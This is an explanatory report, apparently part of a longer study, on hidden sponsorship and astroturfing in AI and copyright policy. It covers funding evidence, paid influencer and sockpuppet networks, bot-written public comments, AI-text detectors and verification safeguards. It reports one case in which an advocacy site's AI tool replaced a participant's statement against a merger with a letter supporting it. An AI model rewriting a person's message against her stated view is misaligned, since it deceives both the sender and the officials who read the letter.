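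Shared staff are easier to find but are weaker evidence of hidden sponsorship. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, also leads the Digital First Project, which commented on the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. An official unaware of the overlap might count the two groups as independent. But Build American AI launched months after the deadline for those comments, so its donors don't obviously explain what Leamer wrote.

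Similar wording is even weaker evidence of payment. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes more than a dozen conservative accounts that, within 27 hours, posted almost identical attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a US bill on chip exports. Two posts had the same typing error, which suggests a shared text but not that anyone was paid.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open | How conclusive about the funder |
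|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording or timing | A common source | Who wrote it, and whether anyone paid | Weak |
| Shared staff | A connection between two groups | Whether one funds or directs the other | Weak |
| Domain and advertising records | Who registered a site or bought an advertisement | Who gave the buyer the money | Moderate |
| Tracked links | Which firm counted the clicks | The firm's client | Moderate |
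| Tax filings | A payment, its size and its year | What the funder wanted | Strong |
| Leaked emails and contracts | Instructions, and sometimes motives | Whether the documents are genuine and complete | Strong once authenticated |
| Subpoenas and court disclosure | Payments and instructions, with penalties for hiding them | Anything outside the case | Strongest |

A file's hidden data, or metadata, can also show who created it. In 2019 several charities submitted written testimony in favour of a bailout for FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt Ohio power company. The metadata showed that a lobbyist for the company had created all of the files. This is stronger evidence of hidden sponsorship than the file name that linked AI Progress's White House letter to the lobbying firm Avoq, because the charities appeared to be speaking for themselves, whereas AI Progress writes openly for its members.

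### What happens after a company gives to a charity

The FirstEnergy case comes from *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), which also tested for a wider pattern. The study matched corporate foundations' grants with comments on proposed US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. It covered 892 large companies that had commented at least once, and about 11,000 non-profits that had both commented and received a grant from a corporate foundation.

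They first asked whether a company and a non-profit were more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had donated to the non-profit that year or the year before. For an average pair in an average year, the chance was 175 in 100,000. A recent donation was associated with an increase of 133 in 100,000, or 76%. The researchers compared each pair with itself in other years, so lasting shared interests, such as those of a drug company and a health charity, can't explain the result. When they also allowed for years in which either side was unusually active, the increase was 46%, and donations made the year after a comment showed no such link.

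The second test compared what the comments said. Software scored how similar two comments were, giving more weight to rare words. After a donation, a pair's comments were more alike than usual by 6.1% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much similarity normally varies. The effect is small and uncertain. Its standard error is 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval is:

6.1 ± 1.96 × 3.5 = −0.8 to 13.0

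That range includes zero. A comparison that did not hold the pair constant gave a more precise estimate of 4.7%, but part of that could come from companies funding charities that already wrote like them. The researchers also measured how negative each comment was, in case charities were using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. They found no sign of that, but donations didn't bring the comments closer in tone either.

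Finally, the researchers compared companies' comments with the explanation that an agency publishes with a final rule. The two were more similar, by 16% of a standard deviation, when a non-profit that the company had recently funded also commented. Agencies that routinely name commenters also cited such companies 33% more often. Both results held after accounting for the companies' spending on lobbying. This suggests that the companies got more of the officials' attention, but it doesn't show that officials changed the rules, because the researchers analysed the explanations and not the legal text.

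Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Some charities may change what they say in return for money. Or a company may look for charities that already agree with it about a coming rule and give them enough money to speak up. Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute in 2010, and the next year both warned regulators that strict mortgage rules would stop people from buying homes. The institute exists to help low-income families get credit, so it may well have said the same without the grant.

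The timing makes it unlikely that shared interests explain everything, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations, since a well-informed company would also donate just before the rule it cared about. The researchers call their evidence "circumstantial". They point out that even if no charity changes its mind, officials can be misled into treating a charity's decision to comment as an independent sign that the issue matters.

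Documents from individual cases can provide evidence that the statistics can't. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light and filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the branch had to support the utilities to get the money. A leaked budget from the oil company Mobil's foundation includes a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil" for most grants.

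It is still uncertain how common this is. A companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3% of large American companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated, which would equal 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying. Both studies predate the dispute over AI training, but a researcher could apply the same method to grants from technology and media companies' foundations and the comments in the U.S. Copyright Office's inquiry.

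### Influencers and anonymous accounts in AI politics

Several investigations in 2026 tried to trace hidden campaigns on AI, though the investigators had no power to demand documents. The campaigns were about chip exports, AI regulation and the industry's critics, not copyright, but the investigations show what the same methods might find in the copyright dispute.

Much of this work appeared in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. In 2025 OpenAI, then fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, subpoenaed the Midas Project and other non-profit critics, partly to learn whether Musk was funding them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the group, said Musk was not. Model Republic's evidence is worth checking with the group's aims in mind, as a paper from a developers' association would be.

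Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. The evidence includes shortened links in their posts, which sent readers almost instantly through an address at mycreator.studio that carried a code for the influencer and the campaign. Readers then reached the article, often at a web address with a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Urban Legend is an influencer marketing company, and an archived copy of its software from December 2023 contains terms promising creators a fee for each tracked action, such as a click or a sign-up.

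Model Republic found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the links and fairly good evidence that it paid the people who posted them, but much weaker evidence about who the clients were. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. The evidence for Nvidia's involvement is largely that several campaigns served its interests, for example by defending its chip sales to China. But others, including members of the Trump administration, also wanted those sales to go ahead. Some campaigns attacked OpenAI as "woke", so the network was probably not working for a single client with a single view.

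Urban Legend declined to comment, and the websites that published the promoted articles did not respond. Model Republic says only that the influencers were "likely" paid. A news report on the investigation, *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026), omits "likely" from its headline, so a reader who saw only the headline would think the payments were proven.

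Six days earlier, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* had described a different operation. More than 400 apparent sockpuppets, accounts run under false identities, had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit since November 2025, generally in Nvidia's favour. They posed as ordinary people such as day traders and a nurse's aide. X listed about 80% of the accounts as based in the United States but warned that nearly all those locations might be wrong. The accounts also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests they were run by a business with several clients.

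Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried to identify their source, so far without success. The evidence that the accounts were fake is stronger than the evidence about who paid for them. Nvidia benefited, but that doesn't show it paid, because an investor in its shares would also have benefited.

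Johnston also worked with the journalist Taylor Lorenz on a June 2026 report about two anonymous X accounts. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Johnston and Lorenz connected both accounts to Build American AI. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as an extreme opponent of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, the second account was worse than a fake supporter, because it could make the industry's real critics look dangerous.

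The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* adds that almost everyone who spread the accounts' posts had ties to Leading the Future. The claim proves little by itself, because the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies and people often share posts they like without having paid for them.

Leading the Future did admit a connection in an earlier case. Johnston had reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. The super PAC replied that it had not known about the platform, that an outside vendor appeared to have used it, and that it had dismissed the vendor. Its position resembles that of the broadband companies in the net neutrality case, whose contractors committed the fraud.

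The best evidence about Build American AI's influencers came from Lorenz, whom it tried to recruit. According to Obsolete, a marketing agency working for the group offered her money to warn her followers about Chinese AI. Agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. A direct offer identifies the client, which a tracked link usually can't do.

Even then, the client's own funders may be in dispute. OpenAI says that it has given Build American AI and the super PAC Leading the Future no money or other support, that it does not direct the super PAC, and that its president, Brockman, donated in a personal capacity. Yet Leamer called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI again denied being one. Both sides accept that Brockman funded the super PAC, but donation records can't show whether he was also acting for the company.

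Build American AI was also recruiting "advocates". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* compares this with Stand With Crypto, which organised local cryptocurrency supporters to write to and call their representatives. Whether such campaigns count as astroturfing depends on what the organisers tell supporters and officials about the sponsor.

People who want stricter AI rules also pay for content. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The institute advertises the programme openly, unlike Build American AI's agencies. But viewers don't see the application form when they watch a video, so each creator should disclose the funding in the video, as an influencer paid by the industry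 should.

### Who paid for the research on copyright

The clearest recent case of undisclosed funding in the copyright dispute involves the rights holders' side. OpenAI discovered that the plaintiffs' lawyers in the New York litigation had paid for one of the main studies they cited, without telling the court. OpenAI asked the court to strike the study on 23 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the court granted the motion in an order dated 6 October, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

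This account comes from OpenAI, which won the motion, and it omits the study's title and the plaintiffs' explanation. Lawyers often pay expert witnesses, and judges take the payment into account because they know about it. If OpenAI's account is right, the fault was that the study looked independent when it wasn't. The study's withdrawal doesn't show that its findings were false.

Technology companies have funded far more copyright scholarship, though the totals are hard to interpret. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group, listed 329 papers that it said Google had supported, on subjects that mattered to the company, including copyright. Nearly half were included only because an author belonged to an institution that took Google's money, and some of the academics objected that the money had nothing to do with their work. Oracle, which was suing Google over copyright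 in software, had confirmed in 2016 that it was funding the watchdog's research on Google.

A useful count of sponsored papers would separate grants for a particular paper from gifts to the author's university, and record whether the paper disclosed either. The Lisbon Council's brief on text and data mining is among the better cases because it disclosed Meta's funding.

Judging advocacy groups takes the same care. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic's request to appeal in the *Bartz* case, has accepted money from Google. But it has also supported antitrust action against Google, which a front group for the company would be unlikely to do.

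### The emails to the European Parliament

In 2018, members of the European Parliament had to judge a mixture of real and sponsored opposition to the directive that now contains the EU's text and data mining exceptions. Most of the dispute concerned a different provision, then called Article 13, which made platforms such as YouTube more responsible for what users uploaded. Opponents feared that platforms would install automatic filters and block lawful posts.

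Members of the European Parliament received large numbers of emails about the EU copyright directive, many with the same wording, and some members suspected that bots had sent them. One source was Save Your Internet, a website that helped people contact their representatives. Copyright for Creativity, the coalition behind it, included digital-rights groups and libraries, but also CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google. Rights holders presented the campaign as Google's work. They were also lobbying hard, and Paul McCartney wrote to members in support of the directive.

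In July 2018 Parliament voted 318 to 278 against fast-tracking the draft. Two months later it approved an amended version. In March 2019, before the final vote, tens of thousands of people marched against the directive in German cities, some with signs saying that they were not bots.

The marches show that many opponents were real, but they don't show that every email came from a different person. If 1,000 people had each written to all 751 members, they would have sent 751,000 emails. Members would have had to count senders rather than messages to know how many people objected.

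Technology companies' support for the website made it easier to object and probably led more people to do so, but it doesn't show that the companies invented the objection. The coalition wasn't a front group, because its membership was public, but someone who received an email from the site could easily have missed CCIA's role.

### What funding says about an argument

Companies look for people who already agree with them, so a payment often results from an opinion rather than causing it. A law professor who thinks training is fair use may attract a developer's grant, just as a songwriter who wants licensing may get a record company's help to speak at a hearing. To argue that money changed someone's mind, an investigator needs evidence from before the payment. In Cleveland, a church leader voiced concerns about a power company's plan, then became the lead signatory of a letter supporting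 it in the same year that the company's foundation gave his church $100,000. That is more suspicious than a grant to a long-standing ally, though he could have changed his mind for other reasons.

Neither sincerity nor payment determines whether a claim is correct. If a developer pays for an estimate of what licensing would cost, other economists can check the data and assumptions. The funding is a good reason to do so, especially when the author has kept the data private or chosen which results to publish.

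Money can also keep arguments from being made. The coal company Peabody stopped its grants to the NAACP's St. Louis branch after the branch criticised coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to a 2019 NAACP paper. A branch that saw this happen might keep quiet about the next rule, and a search of the comments would not reveal what it had withheld.

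## What changes when language models write the comments?

In October 2019 Max Weiss wrote a bot that submitted 1,001 comments through a US government website's online form in four days. The agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was asking for views on changes Idaho wanted to make. According to Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, the text came from the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which Weiss had trained further on real comments. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) reports that the site blocked one of the bot's internet addresses, but comments from the others kept going through. When Weiss stopped and withdrew the fakes, they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments.

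Weiss then asked 108 people, recruited online, to tell the fakes from other comments. Even after practising on easier examples, they classified the fakes correctly only 49.63% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Officials who know Medicaid might have done better, but many of the fakes discussed relevant points, such as how many people would lose coverage, and some described personal experience. Models have also improved a lot since then.

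### Why duplicate detection fails

The synonym-swapped letters in the net neutrality case could be detected because they still shared a structure. A language model can write letters without a template. An organiser could ask it for 1,000 letters against a copyright exception for AI training, each from a different kind of person. One might begin, "I illustrate children's books, and nobody asked before copying my drawings." Another might begin, "My choir paid for its sheet music, so why shouldn't a software company?" These sentences have no three-word sequence in common, so their similarity score is zero. Software that groups comments by meaning might put them together, but it would also include sincere letters that take the same position.

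In January 2023, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) thought ChatGPT was unlikely to cause new problems for public comments because agencies already had safeguards. That may be right where officials weigh the arguments in letters rather than count them. But analysts who want to find a campaign now have to rely more on when comments arrived, who uploaded them and whether the named senders agreed.

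### Sincere people use the same tools

The petition website Change.org introduced a built-in AI writing tool in some countries before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines petitions from one December week before Australians had the tool, and labels 67.9% of those from countries with it as AI-generated, compared with 27.7% of those from Australia. The Australians whose petitions were labelled AI-generated must have either used other software or written the text themselves and had it misclassified. Most people who start a petition presumably want what it asks for, even if they used AI to write it.

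AI help may also let more people take part. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, had people write mock comments on a proposed policy with or without a language model. Those with the model found the task easier, and reviewers rated their comments more highly, whatever the writer's education. But the writers who used the model didn't report understanding the policy any better. A well-argued comment is therefore now weaker evidence that its sender knows the subject. Some analysts classed long, formal submissions to the U.S. Copyright Office's inquiry as expert ones. Used now, that method could mostly identify people who asked a chatbot for a report.

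### When the tool changes the message

A real person can also end up with a letter that she disagrees with. Rachel Antell opposed the merger of the film companies Paramount and Warner Bros., and entered a statement against it on the website of a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities. The site's AI replaced her statement with a letter supporting the merger, according to Antell (2026), in *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*

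The group's spokesman, Tanner Kelly, replied that Antell had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and that thousands of real Californians had taken part. He said the group had strengthened its safeguards to stop the system from inventing personal details. He also argued that she had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign and given a contrary answer to see what would happen. Antell accepts that she understood what kind of campaign it was, but thinks many others would not. The survey has since closed, and the group has not said who pays for it.

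The group concedes the error, so there is little doubt that it happened to Antell. Nobody has shown how many other letters the tool reversed, though the group could find out by comparing people's answers with their letters. The safeguard Kelly described deals with invented details, not reversed opinions. An identity check would have missed the error because Antell was who she said she was.

### The air quality comments in California

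In June 2025 Southern California's air quality regulator was considering rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. It received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, and its board rejected them by 7 votes to 5. A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", to generate the opposition.

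The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the named senders, but Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of senders who knew nothing would be about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, since someone whose name has been misused has more reason to reply. The regulator rightly said it could not reach a conclusion about the whole batch.

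It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* report reprinted by GovTech, claims so in its headline, but its text says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later told Takemura that the company had not used AI tools for this campaign, though it offers them to clients. If three people never agreed to send letters, it hardly matters whether software or a copywriter wrote them.

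The emails also don't necessarily explain the vote. People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But Klink also counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have decided the outcome.

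A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid for at least 85 letters opposing a rule on gas water heaters, and that a software company that uses AI sent them. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the quarter when the council campaigned against the rule. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

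### What AI detectors can measure

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reviews several kinds of detectors for AI text. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. Others, such as Pangram, learn from examples of human and machine writing. A third kind looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that appears in a model's text only if the developer adds it.

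The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports running the AI detector Pangram on 144 comments from two recent Federal Communications Commission proceedings. Pangram classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 showed some signs of AI. In one of these, from a satellite company, the passages about the company's own business looked human and the more routine passages looked AI-assisted. The institute discloses that Claude wrote its post. Neither proceeding attracted a mass campaign, so the result is weak evidence about consultations that do.

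Even the two comments classed as fully AI-generated could be false alarms. Pew Research Center ran a related detector, Open Pangram, on 490,000 web pages. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when few websites could have been using language models. This suggests a false-alarm rate of roughly 1%, though the rate varies with the kind of writing and was below 0.5% on government pages. At 1%, a detector would wrongly flag one or two of 144 human comments.

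The consequences are larger in a large consultation. Suppose a government receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 (5%) are machine-written, and its detector catches 90% of those. The share of flagged comments that are machine-written then depends on how often the detector wrongly flags the 9,500 human comments.

| Human comments wrongly flagged | Machine-written comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Human share of all flagged comments |
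|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 10% | 450 | 950 | 68% |

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written comments, about one in six of the comments it flags is human-written. If it wrongly flags 5%, more than half are. The proportion also rises when machine-written comments are rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 comments were machine-written, even the detector with the 1% error rate would flag 99 human-written comments and 90 machine-written ones. In every case, some of the correctly flagged comments would come from people who had asked a chatbot for help but sincerely held the views they submitted.

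Detectors are more useful for estimating how much of a whole collection is machine-written. In the first row, the detector flags 545 comments, or 5.45%. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them:

machine-written share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (5.45% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 5%

If she assumed a false-alarm rate of 1% when it was really 2%, she would estimate that 6.1% of the comments were machine-written, which is wrong but still useful. She would not know which ones were machine-written, and would not need to reject any.

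### New laws

Some American agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Screening by writing style would reject sincere people's comments along with forged ones. Two recent legislative texts mostly avoid this mistake.

California's SB 1159, signed on 30 September 2026, forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), lets people use AI for their own comments as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would. Chamber of Progress, the technology group that lobbies for AI training as fair use, supported the bill. The ban covers only forgery that uses AI, so if Clevinger's denial is right, it would not have applied to the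 CiviClick letters, even if some were forged. Agencies may also use AI companies' verification tools, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes those as covering audio, images and video, so they may be little help with typed comments.

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require agencies to check whether a human submitted each online comment, label mass comments and, where they publish only one copy, state how many they received. The bill defines a comment as computer-generated if software produced most of its substance, which could include a letter that a sincere person had a chatbot draft. It leaves agencies to decide how to treat such comments.

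### What safeguards cost participants

A confirmation email is the easiest check, since it takes only a working address and one click. It should include the full text of the comment, which would have let Antell stop her reversed letter. But a forger can supply addresses he controls, as the student in the net neutrality case may have done. Weiss suggested CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, but many of these relied on computers being bad at understanding images, which is no longer true.

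Checking identity documents would stop many more forgeries. But it would also discourage comments from people who lack documents or don't want their names on file. An illustrator whose employer uses AI might not comment if her name could leak. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed SB 1159 partly because officials might have to question commenters to find out whether they were human. The Brennan Center supports verification where feasible, with attention to privacy and accessibility.

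Anonymous credentials try to limit each person's comments without revealing who wrote them. In the system that Esiyok, Hanzlik and colleagues (2020), in *TrollThrottle*, propose, it works like this:

1. An approved organisation checks that someone is a real person who has not already registered.
2. The person receives a digital credential, whose secret key stays with her.
3. She signs each comment using the date and a number, up to a fixed daily limit.
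4. If she uses the same number twice in a day, the two signatures match and the website discards the comments. Otherwise nobody can link her comments to her or to each other.

If each identity can post at most τ comments, sending n comments takes at least n ÷ τ identities, rounded up. A consultation could set the limit at one for the whole period, so 20,000 comments would take 20,000 identities. A forger could still buy or steal them, but that would cost much more. The researchers calculated that the extra computing for a day's comments would cost about $1.20 for a newspaper and $3.60 for all of Reddit. The larger burden falls on participants, who have to register with someone they trust, and on people with a good reason to comment more than once.

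Requiring organisers to name themselves and their funders puts almost no burden on participants. It would answer the main open questions about Neighbors for Strong Communities and the Bay Area Council, though an organiser willing to forge signatures might also lie about its funding.

The government can instead choose whom it asks. A random-sample survey takes each person a few minutes and avoids the self-selection of a consultation. A citizens' panel brings together a small, randomly chosen group to hear both sides and discuss them, often over several days. Neither gives everyone a chance to speak, and a random sample would probably miss a photographer who knows exactly why an opt-out fails.

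| Safeguard | Cost to participants | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation email with the full text | One click | Forgers who control the addresses |
| Identity documents | Loss of privacy; exclusion of some people | Stolen documents, altered messages |
| Anonymous credentials | Registration and a limit on comments | Bought or stolen identities, altered messages |
| Disclosure of organisers | Almost none | Organisers who lie |
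| Random-sample survey | A few minutes for those chosen | Detailed knowledge held by a few people |
| Citizens' panel | Several days for those chosen | Most people's views |

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how officials will use the responses. If they want arguments and evidence, a confirmation email and a named organiser are probably enough, because a good point about licensing costs is equally good whoever wrote it. If they plan to publish percentages, as the UK government did, they have more reason to check identities, though that wouldn't make the respondents representative.
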